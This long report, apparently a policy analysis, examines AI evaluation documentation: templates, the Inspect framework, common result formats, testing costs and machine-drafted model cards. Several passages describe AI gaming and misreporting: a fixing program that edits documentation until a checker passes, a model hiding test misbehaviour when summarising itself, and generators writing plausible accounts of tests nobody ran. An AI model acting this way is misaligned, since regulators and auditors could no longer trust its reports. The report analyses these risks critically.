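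The Ontario study is most relevant to regulators who plan to make a form mandatory. If nearly every developer reports completing every field, the regulator learns little about how carefully anyone did the work. Officials could pick a few entries at random and ask for the test logs behind them. This would take developers much less time than an audit of the whole report, and it would make it riskier to invent answers like those the NeurIPS assistant failed to detect.

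#### A trial that would be possible

A trial that compared whole reports would be too small. Suppose reviewers mark each report by the share of STREAM criteria it meets, and the marks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Researchers would then need about 36 reports in each group, or 72 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement at the 5% significance level. Campsie and colleagues had 22 model and system cards to compare in September 2026, and several came from the same companies, so they would not count as 22 independent results.

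Researchers could instead assign individual tests within a report, and give the template only to the people writing up some of them. But people in the same office would soon pass the template to each other, a problem Haynes and colleagues expected in neighbouring operating rooms.

**Example – A trial with evaluators**

A research group recruits 72 people who write up AI evaluations for a living. Each receives the same results from an invented biology test, including the model's answers, the settings and some notes from the team. A computer randomly assigns half to write their report with the STREAM template, and the rest write without it. Everyone records the hours they spend writing. Reviewers who don't know who had the template then mark each report for completeness and check its claims against the original results.

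This design would measure accuracy and writing time as well as completeness. It would understate the total time a report takes, because it would leave out the days a real author spends waiting for a lawyer or another team's data. It could still show whether the template saves drafting time.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is mainly about testing the effects of AI tools on people, but its advice would also suit a trial of a documentation template. It recommends that researchers state in advance what they are comparing and whether they expect one option to be better or merely no worse. They should also report how many people enrolled, finished and entered the analysis, and watch for one group dropping out faster than the other. If busy evaluators gave up on the template and only the most patient finished, it would look more effective than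 it was.

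## Shared evaluation software and common data formats

Even with a template, someone has to copy scores and settings from the test software into the report. A program could do much of that copying if developers ran their tests with the same software, or at least stored the results in the same format. Supporters of shared tools also expect them to make different companies' results comparable, but a score copied automatically isn't necessarily comparable with another company's.

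### How Inspect runs an evaluation

Inspect is a free, open-source framework for running evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. The institute's *Inspect* guide describes an evaluation as a "task" with three parts. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers or marking guidance. The solver produces the answers, with a single call to the model or with an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer marks the answers, for example by matching text or by asking a language model to judge them. Inspect then saves a log of the whole run.

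One example in the guide tests cybersecurity advice. It includes a question about how to store passwords securely, and the target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2. The solver prompts the model to answer in a few words, and the scorer uses a language model to check whether the answer matches the target. Unless the user chooses another grader, the model under test grades its own answers, which the final score alone does not show.

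In a hacking example, an agent searches an isolated computer for a hidden piece of text. It has three attempts and can exchange at most 30 messages. A higher limit on either could raise the score, so a reader needs to know both.

### What a log can put into a report

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Logs* page, a log contains the task, the model, the solvers, the settings, the overall results, and each question with its answer and score. The institute's *Log Viewer* page adds details of the scorer and the code revision. The *Log Dataframes* page describes functions that turn logs into tables with one row per evaluation or per question. A developer could paste such a table into a model report.

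| Report field | What the log supplies | What staff must add |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name of the model tested | Whether it matches the version on sale |
| Questions and runs | The number of each | Why that number was enough |
| Settings | Prompts, tools and limits | Whether these brought out the model's best performance |
| Score and uncertainty | Average and standard error | Which sources of error the figure covers |
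| Sample answers | All of them, so software can pick some at random | Whether they are safe to publish |
| Human baseline | Results, if people did a computing task through Inspect | Who took part and how skilled they were |
| Threat model | Nothing | Who might misuse the model, and how |
| Decision and remaining risk | Nothing | Management's judgement and reasons |

In the earlier example of a 100-question biology benchmark, logs could supply seven of the 20 answers: the sample question, the number of questions, the scoring method, the elicitation settings, the scores with and without web search, and one measure of uncertainty. Staff could already copy five of these by hand, so the software would mostly save them the quickest work. It would also prevent copying mistakes, which matter in a 300-page document.

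The empty cells concern work done before and after the test. In their review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Test logs belong mainly to the analysis stage. A company sets its criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis and decides afterwards whether the results meet them.

A log is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its scores can be edited. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, an outside programmer lists score editing among the features. Correcting a wrongly marked answer is reasonable, but an auditor should ask for the original log as well as the corrected one.

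### Who uses Inspect, and who maintains it

Independent testers have adopted Inspect more visibly than frontier developers have. The institute says in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that it uses Inspect for many of its own frontier evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* why it is switching from its own framework. Its reasons include features that framework lacked and quick answers from Inspect's developers. Other organisations have tools that work with Inspect's logs. Transluce's *Inspect* page, for example, explains how to import them into Docent, its tool for analysing what agents did.

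The UK AI Security Institute says that more than 50 people, including some from frontier labs, had contributed to Inspect by late 2024. But a lab's code contributions don't show that it used Inspect for the tests in its own model reports.

The institute and two partners also created Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made versions of published benchmarks. In a 2025 funding request titled *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that then ran the library, said its users included METR, the research organisation RAND, and CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart. A British institute staff member added that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the one in the library.

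The library is free to use, but maintaining it is expensive. For September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from the institute, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It wanted about three staff and asked donors for another $50,000, which they provided. Users had complained about slow responses, and the engineers had less than two-thirds of the hours they needed to meet their own targets.

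By May 2026 the Inspect Evals library had more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers could no longer keep them all reliable and compatible in one package. They stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May, as *About the Register* explains. Contributors now host the code themselves and submit a short file that points to it. Users install each of these evaluations separately, so an update to one can't break another.

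The new system makes sharing easier but leaves users with more to check, because most quality tests no longer block a listing. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, a submission must still pass checks by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it runs, matches its description and is secure, although a maintainer can overrule the agent. By September, the nonprofit Generality Labs had taken over maintenance and was accepting code changes only from pre-approved contributors (*inspect-evals 0.22.0*, 2026).

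Developers still keep many tests private, partly to keep the answers out of training data. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by the library's maintainers, says there is no standard way to use private test sets without risking a leak. A shared library is therefore least useful for the tests that matter most in a frontier report, such as Anthropic's private questions about biological weapons.

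### Common formats for results

Developers who don't want to change their software could still publish results in a common format. METR's example framework provides a common format for policy text, but test results need one that software can read.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one file per evaluation run. The file records who ran the test, which model they used, the settings, and the results with an explanation of the scoring. A second, optional file holds each question and answer. Converters create these files from the logs of Inspect and two other popular harnesses (programs that put a benchmark's questions to a model and mark the answers). About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design.

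By 4 May 2026 the project's public database had more than 200,000 results, which came in 31 formats and covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These totals show that conversion works on a large scale, but they don't show that developers have adopted the format, because contributors can also collect results from papers and leaderboards.

Many of the records are incomplete. On average across the 31 formats, 100% of records name the model and 96% give the benchmark's source, but only 30% give the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate, and only 23% give the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A converter can't recover settings that were never recorded. Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept incomplete records because a stricter format would exclude most existing results.

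*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with information about each benchmark and model, and shows readers what information is missing. The tool offers a plain-language summary and a technical view. Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that earlier forms and checklists made teams enter the same information repeatedly and never became widely used, so the cards are filled in automatically where possible.

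In about 102,000 results checked with the tool, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have described their settings in system cards that nobody had converted for the database, so the 0% applies to the database and not necessarily to every published document.

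#### Drafts from standards bodies

Standards bodies have made less visible progress on a format. Reuel and colleagues cite NIST AI 800-2, an initial public draft that CAISI issued in January 2026 through the US standards agency NIST, but a draft is not evidence of use. Ziosi and colleagues note that international standards for AI risk management, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mainly address AI built for narrow purposes.

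The choice of format would become urgent if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require machine-readable transparency reports. If each company designed its own file format, software would need a separate converter for each one. *Every Eval Ever* could supply the format for test results, but it has no fields for a company's threat model or its reasons for releasing a model.

### The cost of running the tests

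Shared software saves engineers from rewriting the same code, but it doesn't lower the cost of computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published prices.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | One pass through seven AI research tasks | $140 to $840 |
| GAIA | One agent on a test of general assistance | $7.80 to $2,829 |
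| PaperBench | One agent trying to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 |

The leaderboard cost an average of about $490 for each pairing of model and benchmark. Running each pairing eight times to measure how much the results vary would raise the total to about $320,000. The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. In one comparison, costs differed 33-fold between agent set-ups on identical tasks. On a web browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

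Researchers have cut the cost of simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order, because a few questions account for most of the differences between models. For agent tests, the largest reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Frontier reports increasingly rely on agent tests, so the larger savings apply to a shrinking share of the work. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, suggested that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

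Sharing results could save much more than sharing software. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests because none of them can reuse the others' detailed outputs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Both have an interest in arguing for shared results, since Hugging Face hosts the database and some of its staff helped build it.

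Reusing evaluation results would mostly save money for outsiders, because a developer with a new model has no earlier results to reuse and still has to pay for the first run. But an auditor who reuses the developer's results gives up an independent check. A sensible compromise is to reuse the detailed outputs for most tests and repeat the tests whose results are closest to a danger threshold.

### When a shared tool pays for itself

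Nobody appears to have measured how many hours a shared tool saves on a model report. Marino and Lane predict that software will make compliance cheaper, but their paper is a proposal, and they concede that gathering the necessary information could take a lot of work.

**Example – One tool, five developers**

Suppose a tool takes *D* hours a year to build and maintain. Each of *n* developers writes *m* reports a year, saves *s* hours per report by using the tool, and spends *v* hours per report checking that it worked properly. The net gain in hours is:

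*n* × *m* × (*s* − *v*) − *D*

The three full-time staff that Arcadia Impact wanted would work about 6,240 hours a year, which is a realistic value for *D*. The other numbers are invented. If five developers each wrote ten reports a year, including updates, they would need a net saving of about 125 hours per report to offset the staff's hours.

| Case | Net hours saved by developers | Gain after 6,240 hours of upkeep |
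|---|---|---|
| Five developers, 200 hours saved and 50 spent checking per report | 7,500 | 1,260 |
| Same, but checking takes 80 hours | 6,000 | −240 |
| Same as the first case, but each developer spends 400 hours a year adapting the tool | 5,500 | −740 |
| Twenty developers, no adaptation, 50 hours of checking | 30,000 | 23,760 |

In the first case, 252 hours of adaptation per developer, only about six weeks of one engineer's time, would cancel the gain. If checking takes as much time as the tool saves, adding more developers doesn't help.

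In September 2025, six staff at the British institute and two at CAISI sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback on the library. Users did not fully trust the implementations, so they repeated the quality checks. They also often had to edit the source code to change how a test was scored or run. Arcadia Impact reported this feedback in a request for money to fix the problems, but it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product.

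The result also depends on what developers would do without the shared tool. If all five would otherwise build their own, the fair comparison is between five private tools and the shared one with its checking. In the first case, the shared tool takes 8,740 hours a year, 6,240 for upkeep and 2,500 for checking. It saves time if each private tool would take more than 1,748 hours a year. A developer that needs only a few specialised tests might spend less.

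A developer gains from shared software and formats as soon as they save it more than it spends on checking and adapting them. This can happen before the combined savings exceed the combined costs, because governments and donors have paid for much of the upkeep so far. If too few users contribute, however, the maintainers will have to cut the quality checks that kept users' costs down.

### Why scores differ for the same model

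The best-known example of conflicting scores is LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model. Batzner and colleagues report that two evaluators using different harnesses scored it at 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A gap of about 15 points could easily move a model across a danger threshold.

Two scores can differ even when the model did the same thing. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is *e* raised to the power *L*/*N*, where *L* is the model's total error and *N* is the length of the text. For the same predictions by Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 5.47 when *N* counted tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 when it counted words. A reader who compared the two scores would wrongly think that one model was much worse than another.

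Using the same harness doesn't always produce the same scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite from Stanford, and compared the score on each question with the official record. On one benchmark, the same instructions selected different questions because the order of rows in the data had changed. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the answers probably explains the mismatches.

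The common format made these differences easy to find, but it did not prevent them or always make their cause clear. Reuel and colleagues found similar differences across organisations. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

Agents add another difficulty, because testing two models with the same scaffold is not necessarily fair. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of replicating research, the Claude Code scaffold cost less than the benchmark's own agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it made one model substantially more accurate and the other less accurate.

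#### Checking the shared version against the original

Before adding a benchmark to the library, contributors compared its scores with published ones and investigated any difference of more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues say such differences were fairly common because the original researchers had not published details such as the temperature setting. To save money, contributors often tested only 10% to 20% of the questions or stopped once they had spent $100.

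A small sample makes this check unreliable. Suppose a model's published score on a very large benchmark is 50%, and a contributor tests it on 100 random questions. The standard error is five percentage points, so a correct version of the benchmark would give a score more than five points from the published one about a third of the time. A faulty version could also pass by luck. A developer whose report depends on the benchmark should repeat the check on the full set.

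#### Standard settings and best performance

Settings that make results comparable can be unsuitable for assessing danger. Abbas and colleagues compared models without special prompts or scaffolds because the best ones differ from model to model. This keeps the test consistent, but a frontier developer's risk assessment depends on fully eliciting a model's capabilities.

A report could include results from one run with standard settings, so that readers can compare companies, and one with the developer's best elicitation, to support the risk decision. Doing both costs more than doing one, but the developer has to do the run with its best elicitation anyway, and for a simple benchmark the standard run is usually cheaper.

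### Shared errors and teaching to the test

If every developer uses the same software, one mistake can affect all their reports. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a central library could spread errors and lead the field to neglect abilities its tests don't cover. Arcadia Impact's users reported "silent failures", such as badly configured tools, that lower a model's score without any error message. In a dangerous-capability test, a falsely low score makes the model look safer than it is.

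The main reply is that private software has bugs too, and fewer people look for them. The UK AI Security Institute lists its corrections to Inspect publicly, whereas readers would probably never learn of a bug in a private tool. One recent fix stopped agents' commands from bypassing the record of what they did. A log records the revision of the code, so a developer can work out which of its tests a bug might have affected and rerun them.

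Public logs can also expose faults in the tests themselves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team found in its logs that one scaffold had leaked test data, and removed the scaffold in December 2025. The team's paper also notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit that checks multiple-choice tests for leaked questions, shortcuts and badly written items. It is built on Inspect, partly so that other researchers can extend it easily.

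These replies depend on someone checking the library for faults. Popular benchmarks have many users, but a specialised biology test may have only two or three, all of whom trust the library. When a result decides whether a model can go on sale, a second team could write its own version of the test from the published description. If the two versions give different results, at least one has a fault or the description is unclear.

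A separate danger is that a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. This is a good argument against relying on public questions, but a weaker one against sharing software, because a developer can run secret questions through Inspect and publish the settings and scoring method without the questions. An outside evaluator can do the same with a test the developer has never seen.

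## Drafting reports by machine

Evaluation software can copy scores into a report, and language models can now write some of the text around them. A few tools turn a developer's files into a complete model card in about a minute. Some legal scholars expect AI to remove much of the cost of complying with AI laws, including the cost of writing reports. The published tests of these tools cover fairly short cards for openly available models, so they are more useful for showing which fields a machine gets wrong than for predicting how it would handle a 300-page frontier report.

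### How a card generator works

The chip company NVIDIA explains its tool in *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit* (2026). A user enters a web address, such as that of a code repository, or uploads a file. The tool then works in three stages:

1. **Ingestion.** The software fetches the files, cuts them into short passages and sorts these into documentation, configuration files and code.
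2. **Extraction.** Search models find and rank the passages most likely to contain each answer. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads those passages and writes the answers in the format set by a style guide. The software checks each answer before accepting it and stores the results as structured data. It then uses the same material to write four additional cards on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.
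3. **Rendering.** The software puts the stored answers into a template, and staff can edit the text before they publish it.

The template is separate from the rest of the tool, so a company facing a new disclosure rule can change the headings without rebuilding the tool. It can also choose another language model and run everything on its own computers, which matters if the report is confidential. Oracle runs the tool in its cloud service with a different main extraction model, so NVIDIA's test results may not apply to Oracle's version.

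### How many fields are right

NVIDIA tested the tool on public repositories, including those of DeepSeek-V3, Gemma and Llama. It reports that the tool filled 91% of all fields with meaningful content and that 76% of those filled fields were correct. At those rates, about 69 fields in a 100-field card would be correct.

NVIDIA then deleted the documentation from its test repositories and ran the tool on what was left, mainly code and configuration files. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%. The 28% covers only "verifiable" fields, a different base from the 76%, so the table gives two possible interpretations of it.

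| Test, for a card with 100 fields | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documentation | 69 | 22 | 9 |
| Without it, if the 28% is a share of filled fields | 17 | 44 | 39 |
| Without it, if the 28% is a share of all fields | 28 | 33 | 39 |

NVIDIA's results for individual models aren't quite consistent with its overall figures. The lowest accuracy it lists is about 80%, for the group of models from other companies, so the overall 76% must include something else or use another method of counting. About 89% of fields were complete for that group, so a card with 100 fields would have about 71 right, 18 wrong and 11 blank.

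According to NVIDIA, the tool marks a field "not found" rather than guessing when it lacks the information. The nine blanks are therefore easy to find, but the 22 wrong answers look just like the 69 right ones, so a reviewer has to check all 91 to find the mistakes. A spot check of ten filled fields would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but it would leave most of them in the card.

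**Example – Ten hours of writing**

Suppose a person needs six minutes to write each field, or ten hours for the whole card. With the tool, the reviewer checks 91 fields, rewrites 22 of them and fills in the other nine. This takes just over six hours if each check takes two minutes. At five minutes per check, it takes almost 11 hours, which is longer than writing the card by hand.

The tool fills in 76% of fields correctly, so the reviewer has to write only the remaining 24%. It therefore saves time only if checking a field takes less than 76% of the time needed to write it. Without documentation, and on the less favourable reading, even two-minute checks would bring the total time to more than ten hours.

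The example assumes that every field takes equally long to write. In practice, the tool probably gets the quick fields right and leaves the slow ones to the reviewer. The reviewer can check a licence in seconds, but may have to repeat much of the analysis to check a claim that a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

### Tests by university researchers

No independent test of NVIDIA's tool appears to have been published, but university researchers have tested similar systems. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used 48 detailed cards from popular models on Hugging Face. One of their systems, MCGenie, wrote new cards from the papers and other files in each model's repository. By their count, 26 of the 48 new cards (54%) had no mistakes, and the others had one to three faulty sections each.

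That comes to about 31 faulty sections, or roughly 2% of the total, compared with NVIDIA's 24% of filled fields. The difference is weak evidence of which tool is better. Toma and colleagues used a jury of language models to judge the cards and did not check by hand whether the sections it marked as wrong were wrong. The jury also received only the files that each card cited, so it could have missed contradictions in other files.

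About 60% of the mistakes were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported claims. For example, MCGenie inferred one Korean-language model's language specialisation from its name. Some mistakes came from inconsistencies in the developer's files. The paper on OpenAI's Whisper gives one value for an audio setting, and the configuration file for the tested version gives another. A person who knew the model could have resolved the discrepancy, but MCGenie repeated the paper's value.

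The researchers also removed the papers to see how much MCGenie depended on them. With all the files available, the section on evaluation data was empty in 17 of 48 cards. Of the 26 cards that had a paper, 23 had an empty section once it was removed. This test and NVIDIA's suggest that a generator mostly rearranges what people have already written. A frontier developer may not have that text yet, because the model report is often the first full account of the tests.

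*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 sets of documents. Each language model wrote a card from a research paper alone, and the researchers compared it with a reference card built from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. The best model omitted 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Giving it the other documents hardly helped, so the researchers attribute the omissions to its difficulty in finding facts scattered through long texts. The same difficulty may well affect a report whose evidence is spread across hundreds of files.

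The best model had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to select the passages for the reference cards. Other language models wrote those cards, although people rated a sample of 100. The differences between fields are probably more reliable than the ranking of the models. On average, the models filled more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those on subjects such as ethics and maintenance.

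Completeness was also a poor guide to quality. GPT-5-Mini filled 22% of the reference fields in model cards but scored 4.28 out of 5 for quality, while Gemma-3-27B filled 73% and scored 3.94. A regulator that counted filled fields would rank Gemma-3-27B's cards higher despite their lower quality score. Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as "structured preliminary drafts" for people to check.

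All these tests used language models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't extract a result that isn't in the files.

### Which costs could disappear

The argument that AI will make compliance cheap applies to much more than model cards. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI agents will do a growing share of the compliance work that people now do on computers. The two legal scholars agree on this even though they usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

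On the administrative side, they expect AI to track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, compile and file transparency reports, monitor and report incidents, train staff and correspond with regulators. They also expect it to do some substantive work, such as running evaluations, searching for weaknesses in another model and parts of cybersecurity. The substantive work matters more for the total cost. The Future Society estimated that documentation made up at most 4% of the cost of compliance, so making drafting free would save very little if testing didn't change.

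O'Keefe and Frazier also name costs that AI would not remove. AI agents can't guard a data centre, some adversarial testing needs people, and AI can't shorten a waiting period set by law. A company would still bear the opportunity cost of staff and money it could have used more productively elsewhere.

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects the cost of compliance to fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. He describes compliance as "basically free" already. His definition of burden covers paperwork, including paperwork that needs interpretation and judgement, but not the changes that a law requires in a company's products or behaviour.

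Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of cost. O'Keefe and Frazier count both administrative and substantive costs, while Ohm's claim is about something close to administrative cost alone. Even if Ohm is right, a developer could still have to spend a lot on safeguards. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect that less of the work can be automated than Ohm does.

Ohm's main evidence is that AI can do legal work. He cites randomised experiments in which law students worked faster with AI tools and did better on most tasks. But the students were still doing the work with AI's help, so the experiments support cheaper compliance more than free compliance. He also says that AI can "partially or entirely" automate every supposedly burdensome duty in the EU AI Act. But a partly automated duty can still be expensive, for example if a tool drafts the factual half of a report and leaves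 the risk analysis to specialists.

Ohm concedes that companies would have to pay to set up and run the AI agents, that ambiguous rules would remain difficult, and that AI can't replace people where a rule requires them to confer, as in a board review. Frontier reports involve a lot of such work, including the senior sign-off on Anthropic's Risk Reports.

He answers sceptics that if AI is too unreliable for simple compliance work, governments have all the more reason to regulate it. This may be a good argument for regulation, but in making it he concedes that the cost of compliance would stay high.

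### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Because nobody knows when these savings will arrive, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger". A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work below a set cost.

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the models the law covers. The system could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of dangerous ones and cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, though these numbers are only illustrations. It would also have to be available to every company on fair terms and produce a summary that people could review.

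Existing laws use revenue or training compute to limit which companies pay. A trigger would limit the cost to each company, which would help smaller developers. It would also give anyone who builds the necessary software reason to expect a market.

A harmful model could arrive before the software that can detect it. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier respond that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That may not hold for a specialised biology model that is poor at office work. They also admit that an official who opposed the rule could delay the finding.

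The 1% limit on missed models would also be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find no misses. If 300 such models already existed, the law would be far too late, and creating some deliberately for the test would be risky. Officials might instead accept weaker evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier also note that someone could use the automated test as a training signal to build the kind of model it is meant to detect.

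A trigger could work for factual fields, though these are already cheap to fill in. It would suit some other reporting duties less well. The human baseline in STREAM's sample answers would cost up to $24,000 in basic pay, and AI can't replace the people whose scores the baseline reports. If a legislature applied a $10,000 limit to a rule that required such a baseline, the rule might never take effect, and readers would then go without some of the information they need most.

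### Good prose about work that nobody did

An unfinished report used to look unfinished, but a language model can write a confident paragraph about a test that nobody ran. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act, used a language model to write the documentation to be judged. The instructions included a short description of an AI system and a profile of how well it complied, and asked for realistic and consistent technical facts. This is a sensible way to make test material, but a careless company could use the same method to write its own documentation.

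A generator can also create this problem when nobody intends to deceive. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches a model's own paper and web page, then fills the remaining gaps with material adapted from the cards of similar models. This may be harmless for a field on common uses, but in a frontier report it could replace a missing safety test with a plausible account of a test done on another model. Leaving the field blank would be more useful, because readers would then know that nobody had the answer.

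Automated checking can make this worse. Marino and Lane propose one program, the "Inspector", to find breaches of the law, and another, the "Mechanic", to fix them until the Inspector finds none. The Mechanic can retrain a model or correct its data, but it can also edit the documentation. If editing is the easiest way to pass, the Mechanic may improve the report without changing the model. In the NeurIPS experiment, a language model similarly raised the scores of checklist answers without any change to the papers.

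Marino and Lane recognise that wrongly finding a system compliant is an especially serious mistake, and they want the Inspector to have complete and current information. But they say verifying information from outside suppliers is still an open problem.

Checks tied to specific evidence are more promising. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 criteria that software can test whenever a company changes its AI system. They report that these checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit of two business systems, a high-risk advice chatbot and a content generator. The sample was small, and neither system was a frontier model. A developer could still use the approach for simple questions, such as whether each score in a report has a matching test log.

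O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections or be presumed compliant unless shown otherwise. They would deny these benefits to companies that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. But regulators would have to inspect some of the original records to enforce that condition, so they could not safely cut inspections very far.

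### When the model describes itself

A frontier developer's best tool for drafting a report may be the model the report is about. A model that tends to overstate its reliability could repeat the error in the report, and one that hides misbehaviour during tests could leave evidence of it out of a summary. Zhang, Li and colleagues guarded against a milder form of this bias by using a model from a different family to edit the drafts.

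A developer could do the same, but sending an unredacted report to a competitor's model could expose trade secrets. The developer could avoid this risk by running an openly available model on its own computers, which NVIDIA's tool already allows. The outside model might be weaker and make more mistakes, but it would not be describing itself.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much frontier developers rely on models to write or review their reports. Ohm cites reports from 2025 that Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. That figure may not cover any assessments of new frontier models, which could all fall within the other 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic have described automated tests in their system cards, such as OpenAI's search for jailbreaks, but a company can automate a test and still have people write up the results.

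Disclosing machine drafting would take little effort. A developer could add a sentence naming the model, the sections it drafted and the people who checked the text. This would help auditors decide where to look first.

### Longer reports and automated readers

Faster drafting may produce longer reports. The time it takes to write a section is one reason to leave it out, and a company that fears a penalty has little reason to cut anything once writing takes almost no time. Some evidence suggests that easier drafting can also lower quality. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues cite an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face, which found that documentation got worse as model cards became more templated and automated.

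Lawmakers may also ask for more if compliance becomes cheap, and Ohm warns that their rules could become too complex for people to understand. He describes a German copyright case in which website owners had banned the copying of their images for AI training, but only in ordinary terms of service. The court in Hamburg decided that these terms counted as "machine readable" because language models can now read them, which extended what the law expected companies to do.

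The main reply is that regulators can automate their reading too. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that government AI systems could analyse companies' comments on proposed rules and answer requests for guidance almost immediately, while keeping confidential details from human officials unless a dispute arose. An official with a 300-page report could use a model to find every passage on elicitation, then read them in full. This would save time without relying on the model's assessment of the report.

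Regulators could also use software to put different companies' reports into the same order. Toma and colleagues tested a second system, MCTidy, which moves the contents of an existing card into a standard template. For the median card, only 4.5% of the individual facts went missing, and fewer than 2% of sections contained misplaced material. About 10% of sections needed corrections for invented or misread content, mostly in descriptive sections such as intended users and ethics. These results are more reliable than those for newly written cards because people checked the missing facts and the invented content.

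A regulator could use such a tool to compare two frontier reports without asking either company to rewrite anything. The regulator would need links back to the original passages, because losing 4.5% of a long report could mean losing its most important warning. If both sides rely entirely on models, a company could submit a report that nobody on either side has read closely. Each side therefore needs a named person who has read the main conclusions and the evidence for them.
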